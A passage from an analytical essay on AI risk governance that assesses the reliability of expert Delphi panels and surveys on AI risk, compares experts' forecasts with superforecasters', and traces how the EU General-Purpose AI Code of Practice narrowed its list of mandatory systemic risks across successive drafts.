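Several measures closely related to disclosure did well. The ranges show the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

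| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |

The results give some support to the kinds of duty that later appeared in the state laws. But Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. Almost any safeguard looks good under those conditions. Real incident reports may be late, vague or unread, and the survey does not measure how much of the benefit would remain if they were. Only about 8 per cent of the respondents worked in industry, so the survey also provides little evidence of whether the people who would have to do the work consider it practical.

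The advantage of a single round over a Delphi study is that experts can't influence one another's answers, so if 85 per cent agree, they reached that view separately. The disadvantage is that an expert who misunderstood a measure never finds out. In a second round, an expert who had taken "incident reporting" to mean public reporting could have learned that others meant a confidential report to a regulator, and might have answered differently.

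### From severity to disclosure

Uuk and colleagues chose the four risks before they consulted anyone, and Saeri and colleagues asked about severity, vulnerability and responsibility. Neither team asked which risks firms should disclose, and no published panel may have answered that question directly.

In their study of 200 large companies, Saeri and colleagues use the panel's ratings to infer which risks each company should acknowledge, given its industry and its role in AI. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses the same ratings to look for gaps in federal AI documents. This is a reasonable way to find neglected subjects, but it means that both companies and governments are now judged against one panel's answers from late 2025.

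The severity of a risk does not by itself show that firms should report it. A race between countries can be a severe risk even if no single firm has much to say about it. A firm may also know a lot about a moderate risk that nobody else can observe, such as fraud by its own users. And an expert might reasonably rate pathogens as the gravest risk on the list but still want developers to tell the public very little of what they know about them.

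A standard-setter could ask panel members, for each risk, whether every frontier developer should publish an assessment, send one only to a regulator, or do neither. Members would also say what a reader could do with the information that they couldn't do without it. All members should see the same sample disclosure, because otherwise one might vote with ten pages of test results in mind and another with a paragraph of reassurance.

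## How far a panel's agreement can be trusted

If a legislature wrote the Delphi study's five most severe risks into law, a firm required to report on them could ask whether a second panel would have picked the same five (reliability), whether the panel was right about the danger (accuracy), and whether severity ratings show which risks firms should have to disclose (relevance). A panel can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, panelists who all rely on the same flawed source might agree almost perfectly and still be wrong.

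### Parallel panels in medicine

Nobody seems to have put Saeri and colleagues' questions to a second panel. The best evidence on reliability comes from medicine, where researchers have put the same questions to several panels at the same time. One test examined a method that the research organisation RAND developed with the University of California, Los Angeles. Panel members rate, from 1 to 9, whether an operation's benefits outweigh its risks for a specified type of patient. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* explains that the operation is classed as appropriate if the median rating is 7 to 9 and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, unless the members disagree too widely.

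Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, formed three nine-member panels on hysterectomy and three on coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. They drew the members at random from experts nominated by medical societies, keeping the mix of specialties similar. The three panels for each procedure then rated the same patients separately.

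| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure is inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Heart procedure is necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two panels would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the panels agree no more than chance would predict, and a kappa of 1 means that they agree perfectly. Suppose two panels each choose six of the Repository's 24 risks for a mandated list, and four of their choices are the same. They agree on the four risks that both include and the 16 that both leave out, which is 20 of 24, or 83.3 per cent, even though a third of each list is missing from the other. Two panels choosing six risks at random would agree on 62.5 per cent on average. The panels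 therefore agree 20.8 percentage points more than chance would predict, out of a possible 37.5, which gives a kappa of about 0.56.

The same arithmetic explains how the heart panels could agree 95 per cent of the time with a kappa of only 0.52. Both figures are possible if each panel called roughly one scenario in 20 inappropriate, in which case most of the agreement came from scenarios that neither panel called inappropriate. A mandated list is also a small selection from a larger set, so a high percentage of agreement is weak evidence that two panels would select the same risks.

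Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients and found that the proportion of operations classed as inappropriate could be twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. They called the method "far from perfect" and concluded that it could help to compare populations but should not by itself direct an individual patient's care.

Later descriptions of the method are more favourable. A 2012 review by Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, including Shekelle, concludes in its title that *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*. *Quality indicators for Palliative Day Services* goes further and credits the method with "a high level of reproducibility". A standard-setter who hears that a panel method is well validated should ask for the kappa and which judgement it applies to, since the heart panels agreed much more on which operations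 were necessary than on which were inappropriate.

### Converging within a panel

An experiment on defining a term comes closer to the task of choosing risks. In *Conducting Online Expert Panels*, Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011) asked 119 professionals which of 11 features belong in the definition of "continuous quality improvement", an approach to improving health care. They randomly assigned the professionals to four online panels, two with about 20 members and two with about 40. Members rated the features, saw how their own panel had answered, discussed the results anonymously and rated the features again. A panel accepted a feature if more than two-thirds of its members rated it above 3 out of 5.

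Discussion reduced disagreement within the panels in 36 of 43 judgements, but agreement between the panels was modest, with a kappa of 0.36.

| Panels that accepted the feature | Number of features |
|---|---|
| All four | 3 |
| Three | 5 |
| Two | 1 |
| None | 2 |

Any one of these panels would have produced a credible definition of six to eight features, but only three features were accepted by all four panels after discussion. The rest depended on who was on the panel. Before the discussion, all four had also accepted a fourth feature, but support for it in one small panel then went from 8 of 12 members to 6 of 10, just short of two-thirds.

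Agreement within one panel is poor evidence that another panel would reach the same answer. Members of a Delphi panel see their own group's results and move towards them, so a group that starts with different views may settle on a different answer. Agreement between panels was a little higher when they were larger, with a kappa of 0.38 between the two large panels and 0.24 between the two small ones. Khodyakov and colleagues had decided beforehand that a kappa of 0.2 would be acceptable. That threshold is reasonable for a first trial of online panels, but low for a list that firms must follow or pay a fine.

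Both experiments probably show panels at their best, because the organisers drew all the members from a single pool. Panels recruited by different institutions in different countries would presumably differ more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much a panel's membership matters in forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks the panel's experts to predict AI progress. Disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

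The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked the same people the same question twice. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares 264 panellists' ratings, made nine months apart, of AI's likely effect on society by 2040. The ratings use a ten-level scale, where level 7 is comparable to credit cards and level 8 to electricity. About 74 per cent of panellists stayed within one level of their first answer, 15 per cent rose by more than one and 11 per cent fell by more than one. Even a one-level change can be large, such as the step from credit cards to electricity. But AI changed a great deal in those nine months, so some of the movement was probably sensible updating.

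Harold Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975) attacked the Delphi method as unscientific and its consensus as partly a product of pressure to conform. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments on the method and found that Delphi groups usually gave more accurate answers than ordinary discussion groups or a simple average of separate answers. Many of those experiments used students and questions with known answers, so they are limited evidence of how accurately a panel can estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2030.

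Studies define "consensus" differently. If 70 per cent of a panel supported including a risk, Khodyakov and colleagues would report a consensus. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* would report moderate consensus, its grade for agreement from 61 to 94 per cent. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, which used Delphi to write rules for reporting Delphi studies, required 75 per cent, so it would report no consensus. *Defining consensus* (Diamond and colleagues, 2014), a review that Saeri and colleagues consulted for their own rule, found that 75 per cent was the typical threshold among studies that used a percentage.

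### What the Delphi study's rankings can support

Saeri and colleagues' top five risks differ in mean severity by only 0.05, from 3.44 to 3.49. If every expert who rated false information, which ranked fifth, had moved five of their 100 percentage points up one severity level, its mean would have risen by 0.05 and it would have tied for first.

The estimates of catastrophe are further apart. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval for each, which they calculated by bootstrapping. They drew many simulated panels at random from the real answers and measured how much the average varied between them.

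| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The first two risks cannot be ranked on these figures. Even if the two sets of raters are treated as separate groups and the averages as exactly right, a rough calculation suggests that a second panel recruited in the same way would reverse the order about 45 per cent of the time.

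The difference between dangerous capabilities and false information is more likely to be real, even though their intervals overlap slightly. By the same rough method, a gap of 8.7 points would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. With 24 risks to compare, a few such gaps will arise by chance. The panel can't put neighbouring risks in order, but it can probably distinguish the top of the list from the bottom.

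The finding that 18 of 24 risks have more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe is also less certain than it sounds. False information is one of the 18, but its interval extends below 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues note that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks above or below the 10 per cent threshold.

Some averages also come from only a few raters. Environmental harm, which stayed at 12 per cent even with mitigations, had 34. If one of them changed an answer from 80 to 10 per cent, the average would fall by about two points, enough to bring it down to the line. The same change by one of the 163 experts who rated lack of transparency would move that average by less than half a point.

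The ranking also depends on the question asked. Overreliance, in which people trust or depend on AI systems too much, came eighth when the whole panel chose its top concerns but 20th when self-declared experts rated severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen risks that were prominent but outside their expertise, or that they cared about something the severity scale doesn't measure. The second explanation seems plausible, because millions of mildly unhealthy attachments to chatbots would be hard to place on a scale whose highest level starts at a million deaths. A standard-setter would therefore have a good case for including overreliance if it asked about top concerns, but would drop it early if it asked about severity.

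### Agreement at the top of the scale

The panel's rate of consensus was 81 per cent for "extremely vulnerable" ratings and 14 per cent for "moderately vulnerable" ones. Saeri and colleagues take this as a sign that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, but the upper limit of the scale could produce much of this pattern on its own.

In the invented example below, 100 experts rate how vulnerable two groups of people are. Their opinions are spread equally widely for both groups, but each expert thinks the second group is two points more vulnerable. The scale stops at five, so experts who would rate a group higher than that give it a five.

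| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of one | 10 | 0 |
| Ratings of two | 20 | 0 |
| Ratings of three | 40 | 10 |
| Ratings of four | 20 | 20 |
| Ratings of five | 10 | 70 |
| Median | 3 | 5 |
| Within one point of the median | 80% | 90% |
| Exactly on the median | 40% | 70% |
| Consensus? | No | Yes |

The second group passes every version of the study's consensus rule and the first group fails them all, although the experts disagree equally about both. Unusually high and unusually low opinions both count against consensus in the middle of the scale, but only low ones do at the top. The requirement that most ratings fall exactly on the median also favors the second group, because a median of five already means that about half the experts chose five.

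Saeri and colleagues call their rule conservative and say that results which pass it reflect genuine agreement. They may be right in many cases, since it isn't surprising for experts to agree that ordinary users are exposed to AI's failures. But the contrast between 81 and 14 per cent is weak evidence that experts know more about extreme vulnerability than about moderate vulnerability. The study's data are public, so a statistician could estimate how much of the contrast remains after allowing for the limit.

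### Who took part and who paid

The researchers could track responses to 826 invitations, sent to people in their own database or recommended by colleagues. Of these people, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey, a fairly good response for this kind of work. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* invited 1,072 experts, of whom 91 (about 8 per cent) finished its first round. Other members of the AI panel nominated themselves on a public form or joined through professional networks.

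A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who declined would have answered differently. Suppose the 20 per cent who took part put the chance of a catastrophe at 21 per cent, and the 80 per cent who declined would have said 10 per cent. The average among everyone invited would then be about 12 per cent. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, especially about the risks they work on.

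Some panel members also dropped out, and 79 per cent finished all three rounds. If members who found the exercise unconvincing were more likely to leave, the final answers would show more agreement than there was in the original panel.

Saeri and colleagues report that 79 per cent of their experts came from Europe or North America. Only 211 of the 272 gave a region, so the true share could be between 61 and 84 per cent. Two of the 211 came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. This may matter little to a Californian legislator, but an international body would have reason to wonder whether experts in Lagos or São Paulo would give the same priority to risks such as unequal performance across groups.

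The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, had no influence on how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. The five core researchers declare no competing interests. Two of the paper's many other authors work for the bank. A bank would be interested in which industries are vulnerable, the subject of half of the 28 ratings for each risk, but it is hard to see what it would gain from the order of the 24 risks.

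Many panel members also co-wrote the paper and have some stake in how readers receive it. The researchers reply that members answered anonymously and that only combined results appear, so no individual could do much to shape them. This is a good answer to worries about one member with an agenda, but it does less to address the influence of a view that most of the panel shares.

### Experts and forecasters

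A panel could be perfectly reliable and still wrong about the chance of a catastrophe. One way to look for error is to compare specialists with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought the two groups together in 2022 to forecast threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants had incentives to forecast accurately and argue persuasively.

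The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Debate did little to reduce this roughly eightfold difference. If the Delphi panel's estimates were too high by the same factor, its highest figure, 21.5 per cent, would fall below 3 per cent, well short of the 10 per cent line.

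Saeri and colleagues concede that their panel may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. They chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They present the figures as a summary of beliefs rather than real-world frequencies. They also say the estimates are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. That is a wide margin, since an estimate of 20 per cent would count as consistent with one of 2 per cent.

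The tournament and the Delphi study are difficult to compare directly because their questions differ. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's was one million deaths or a comparable harm. Given the higher threshold, the tournament's estimates for 2030 were naturally much lower, at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

The extinction figures above are medians, but the Delphi study reports means, which a few very high answers can pull upwards. If eight experts say 5 per cent and two say 80 per cent, the mean is 20 per cent and the median is 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, so the medians could be well below the means.

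Later scoring has not shown whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters about extreme risks. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, though they made different mistakes. People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than people who did badly.

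| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance given to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did |
| Average chance given to the actual AI results on four tests | 9.7% | 24.6% | They occurred |
| Cost per kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
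| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Experts expected more change than superforecasters in every row. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Knowledge of the field may partly explain their better AI forecasts, but a general tendency to expect rapid change in their own subject would have produced the same results.

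The scoring also gives some support for using panels. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, although it was not clearly more accurate than a formula that continued existing trends.

### The 2026 evidence on AI progress

More recent forecasts have been too low, whereas critics of the Delphi study worry about estimates that are too high. At the end of 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A note at the end qualifies this because the test had only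 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had solved three between them.

A second case came in the spring of 2026. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human. When a survey of experts opened, the best system could complete tasks of up to 1.5 hours 80 per cent of the time. The experts predicted that this figure would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

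Other forecasting exercises have found similar errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, run from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. The experts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters had not. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and also found that superforecasters underestimated progress, AI experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were generally too optimistic. Todd counts his own forecasts among the underestimates.

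Other records are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast close to the result on four of five tests. On the fifth, a cybersecurity test, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low, which is a concern for anyone relying on experts to judge the risk of cyberattacks. People who expect very fast progress have overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed a scenario from their own organisation and found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

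If experts exaggerate danger and underestimate progress, the two errors do not necessarily cancel out. Progress forecasts concern what AI systems can do, while the Delphi estimates concern how much harm follows, which also depends on attackers, defences and luck. A system might write excellent malware years earlier than forecast but cause little harm because defenders have the same system.

An error that affects all 24 risks equally would not change their order. An uneven error could, and the cybersecurity result suggests that experts' errors are uneven. The exact level of risk may matter less for a decision about disclosure, because even a 2 per cent chance of a million deaths within five years would be a good reason to make firms report on a risk.

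### Whether the panel answered the right question

Saeri and colleagues asked the panel about severity, vulnerability and responsibility, but not about disclosure. They say they also did not ask which remedies would work or what those remedies would cost. They point out that a grave risk may be almost impossible to reduce, while a moderate one may be easy to fix. A reporting duty might do more good for the moderate risk.

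The panel also rated harm from AI in general, whereas a standard for frontier developers covers only a small number of models. Some of the harm the experts had in mind, such as biased hiring decisions, may come from specialised systems outside the standard. The estimates end in September 2030, but a legislature may keep its list of risks for much longer.

Asking about disclosure directly would fix the mismatch, but it would be harder for the experts, who would have to compare a world in which firms report on a risk with one in which they don't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that an ordinary conditional forecast predicts what tends to happen when something else happens, but a policymaker needs to know what the policy would cause. Firms that publish more about cyberattacks might suffer fewer of them because careful firms both publish more and protect themselves better.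 An expert who reasoned from that pattern would conclude that disclosure reduces attacks when it might have no effect.

Readers can also mistake which question a panel answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gives a median chance of 80 per cent that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, under a demanding definition. A legislature that cited the figure simply as the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 would misstate the forecast.

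### Checks before a ranking enters a standard

Medical researchers have checklists for Delphi studies, including one reprinted in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, under which organisers should define consensus in advance, test their materials and avoid steering the experts. A body that plans to turn a ranking into a legal duty should require more. The table lists what it could require and how far the Delphi study of 272 experts would meet those requirements.

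| Check | The 2025 Delphi study |
|---|---|
| A second panel answers the same questions without seeing the first panel's results, and the organisers publish kappa | No second panel |
| The organisers fix one consensus rule in writing before the first round | The paper gives three versions of the rule |
| Every rank comes with an interval and the number of raters | Yes, for the chance of catastrophe |
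| Risks that the data cannot separate share a tier | No, though readers can form tiers from the intervals |
| The report gives medians as well as means | Means in the main results; the data are public |
| The organisers compare participants with people who declined or dropped out | Response and completion rates only |
| Practised forecasters answer some of the same questions | No; only a loose comparison with forecasting platforms |
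| Some questions have answers within two years, so that somebody can score the panel | No; the estimates run to 2030 |
| Experts say whether disclosure would help, and who should receive it | No |
| The funder's role is public | Yes |

The second panel is the most important of these and need not take much extra effort. *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care for Youth*, a plan for an online Delphi study, includes two panels and a test of whether their results match. Saeri and colleagues could have divided their 272 experts at random into two panels of 136. Environmental harm would then have had about 17 raters per panel, above the minimum of ten that they set for a stable result. With four panels, it would have had only eight or nine per panel.

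A researcher can also test a finished study more easily, by randomly splitting the first-round answers into two halves and counting how many risks appear in the top five of both. Later rounds can't be used because participants have by then seen each other's answers. A ranking that fails this test should not be in a statute. Even a ranking that passes still needs testing on people the organisers did not recruit, because the split shows only how much the ranking depends on which volunteers happened to be in each half.

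Questions with early answers would have to be specific, such as whether any developer will report a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion of damage by the end of 2028. The incident reports that the state laws require could supply some of the answers, but the agencies that receive them in confidence would have to do some of the scoring themselves.

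## Consulting firms, civil society and lawmakers

People responding to a consultation can dispute the questions as well as answer them, whereas members of an expert panel only answer them. A firm can explain that it has no way to test for a risk, and a campaign group can argue that the drafters have misread the law. The EU Code of Practice is a good case for studying how such objections change a list of risks, because its drafters published three versions before the final text.

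### Who wrote the Code and who decided

The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the four working groups for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for models with systemic risk, and their nine leaders wrote the chapter that lists the risks. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office chose the 13 for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests in the outcome.

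They already knew the subject. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, also led the International AI Safety Report. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair for governance, co-wrote the reporting scheme that Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024. The same few dangers appear in all three documents partly because some of the same people worked on them.

The working groups and workshops had about 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They came from industry, universities and civil society, and included representatives of member states. An initial consultation drew 427 submissions, a survey on the first draft drew 354, and a survey on the second drew 336. The European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked respondents to rate every section, measure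 and sub-measure, and promised that the final Code would reflect the submissions "as far as possible". The chairs also held workshops for the firms that would have to comply, and met representatives of member states and the European Parliament.

The chairs decided what went into each draft, and participants had no vote on the text. The AI Office and the AI Board, which includes the member states, had to assess whether the finished Code was adequate. Each developer could then choose whether to sign it.

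### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

The AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65), which sets three conditions:

- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.
- The risk has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
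- The harm can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

The EU definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, so it can cover gradual harms that the American state laws exclude. But the lack of a threshold also makes it vague. Careful readers can disagree about what "specific to" means, and much of the dispute over the Code was about that phrase.

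Article 55(1) requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level". This duty applies whether or not a developer signs the Code, and whether or not the Code names the risk.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the dissemination of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Recitals are explanatory passages printed before the articles of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article. Recital 110 adds that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. It then lists the risks that "international approaches" have identified so far, in wording close to the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed under the Hiroshima Process.

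### The list through three drafts

The drafts show that large-scale discrimination was on the mandatory list in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and became optional in the third draft of March 2025. Secondary accounts differ on when this change happened. The last column of the table comes from the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

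| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
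| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | An example to draw upon |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Firms must consider it | Optional | An example to draw upon |
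| Privacy | Optional | Firms must consider it | Optional | An example to draw upon |
| **Mandatory categories** | **6** | **5** | **4** | **4** |

The drafters cut the mandatory list from six categories to four by dropping discrimination and moving automated AI research into a neighbouring category, where it remains. These four are the Code's specified risks, which signatories must always assess. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks themselves.

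Manipulation appeared in every version, but its definition changed each time. The first draft included large-scale misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The second narrowed it to large-scale manipulation that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values, such as election interference. The third defined it as a model distorting people's behaviour so that they take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, with significant harm on a large scale. The final version covers the strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, and mentions democratic processes again.

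If a chatbot mistakenly gave millions of people the wrong date for an election, the first draft would probably have covered this as misinformation. The final definition probably wouldn't, because nobody would have used the model strategically to distort what people believe. The headings alone don't show this change.

### The criteria for choosing

The drafters published a list before they published criteria for it. In the first draft, beside the six mandatory risks, they asked participants what should decide whether a risk is systemic. In the second, they set out the considerations they had used. Some came from Article 3(65). Others concerned the nature of the harm: whether it strikes fast, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do great damage. The rest were practical:

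- International frameworks recognise the risk.
- Developers can assess it, or could reasonably develop a way to do so.
- Somebody has already shown that aspects of it can be assessed.

The practical criteria favour risks that already have tests. This makes a list easier to comply with, but gives researchers less reason to develop tests for neglected risks. A lack of tests cannot explain why discrimination was dropped from the list, though, since researchers had been measuring bias in language models for years.

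A new criterion can't explain the change either. Both drafts considered whether a risk was specific to advanced capabilities, and the considerations about the nature of the harm hardly changed. The drafters removed discrimination from the list between December and March, so they had either reinterpreted the same test or begun to apply it more strictly.

### Whether discrimination is specific to frontier models

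In the third draft, the drafters briefly explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act or other EU laws would handle them better, including the data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The chairs repeated the first reason in a July statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition.

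This argument has some merit. An employer can discriminate with a small, old model or a simple scoring formula, and a more capable model isn't necessarily more biased. But a weak model cannot give expert help with a pathogen.

But the drafters could not apply the test very strictly without losing other items on their list. Weak models can write fraudulent emails and political propaganda, so a strict test would have excluded cyber offence and manipulation. The drafters kept both by limiting them to the versions that need an advanced model, such as "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". They could have treated discrimination the same way. In December they had described it as large-scale and illegal, giving the example of models used widely in high-stakes automated decisions.

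Widespread use of one model could make discrimination systemic, leaving an applicant unable to find work anywhere even if no single decision is more biased. In an invented example, ten employers each use a different hiring tool, and each tool has a 20 per cent chance of unfairly rejecting a particular qualified applicant. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same judgement each time, the chance is 20 per cent.

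The drafters could fairly reply that this harm comes from the model's reach, while the Act's first condition concerns its capabilities. But reach and capability are hard to separate in practice, since employers adopt a model widely because it is capable enough to do the whole job, and Recital 110 lists both as factors that increase systemic risk. The Act's wording allows discrimination to be put on the list but does not clearly require it.

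The drafters' second reason is weaker legally. Article 3(65) has no exception for risks that other laws cover, and releasing a pathogen or attacking a hospital's computers is also already a crime. The reason is stronger in practice. An employer knows how it uses a hiring tool and the model's developer often doesn't, so duties on hiring systems may do more good than duties on models. But the drafters had already noted in the second draft that, in select cases, a developer might be able to assess a risk but not mitigate it. They could have kept discrimination as a risk for developers to assess and left the remedies to employers.

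Tying systemic risk to the most advanced models also means that a risk could stop counting as systemic even as it becomes more widespread. Suppose only three models can help with a certain kind of fraud this year, but 50 cheaper ones can in two years. On the drafters' reading, the risk may then no longer be specific to the frontier, so firms could stop treating it as systemic. This problem affects only risks outside the four specified ones, because signatories must assess those four in any case.

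### The objections from lawmakers and rights groups

CDT Europe, a digital-rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025) that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly. It pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and that Recital 110 names bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. According to the final Code, the drafters chose the four risks after taking into account international approaches and the recital, which lists internationally recognised risks.

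| Risk in Recital 110 | Place in the final Code |
|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse, or unintended problems of control | Loss of control; the other specified risks cover some kinds of misuse |
| CBRN risks | Specified risk |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Specified risk |
| Use of tools, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure | Mostly a source of risk; cyber offence covers attacks on infrastructure |
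| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Part of loss of control |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | An example to draw upon; bias is also a source of risk |
| Disinformation, and harm to privacy | Disinformation partly under harmful manipulation; privacy an example to draw upon |
| An event that sets off a chain reaction | A characteristic that firms consider when judging any risk |

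Discrimination and privacy are the main harms on the recital's list that the specified risks leave out. This supports CDT's complaint that the selection was uneven. It doesn't prove the omission broke the law, because the recital only records a need to "pay attention" to these risks. Harm to fundamental rights is also just one way to meet the definition's second condition, and a risk must meet the first condition too.

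Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act went further and called the change "dangerous, undemocratic". They objected that a code of practice was being used to narrow a text that elected legislators had agreed. Strictly, the Code cannot narrow the Act, because Article 55(1) requires developers to deal with systemic risks even if the Code omits them. Under its preamble, following the Code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

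The lawmakers' concern was reasonable in practice. The AI Office uses the Code to check what signatories have done, and a busy regulator will probably look first at the risks that every signatory must cover. A firm that left out discrimination could cite the drafters' note in its defence. In December the drafters had noted a related difficulty, that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code. They suggested that some of the taxonomy might fit better in official guidelines.

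In a joint letter (CDT, 2025), civil-society groups argued that the Code, which is meant to serve as a bridge to a formal European standard, would be a poor model for one if it mentioned fundamental rights only for information, without telling firms where to start investigating. They also noted that the third draft's commitment on external assessment applied only to systemic risks that developers had identified themselves. A developer that decided discrimination was not systemic would therefore avoid both its own assessment and an outsider's.

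The letter also accused the drafters of departing from the international scientific report on AI safety, the series that Bengio led. This argument is less persuasive because the report makes no policy recommendations. Describing discrimination there as a real harm of general-purpose AI is consistent with leaving it off a mandatory list for frontier models.

### Images of abuse

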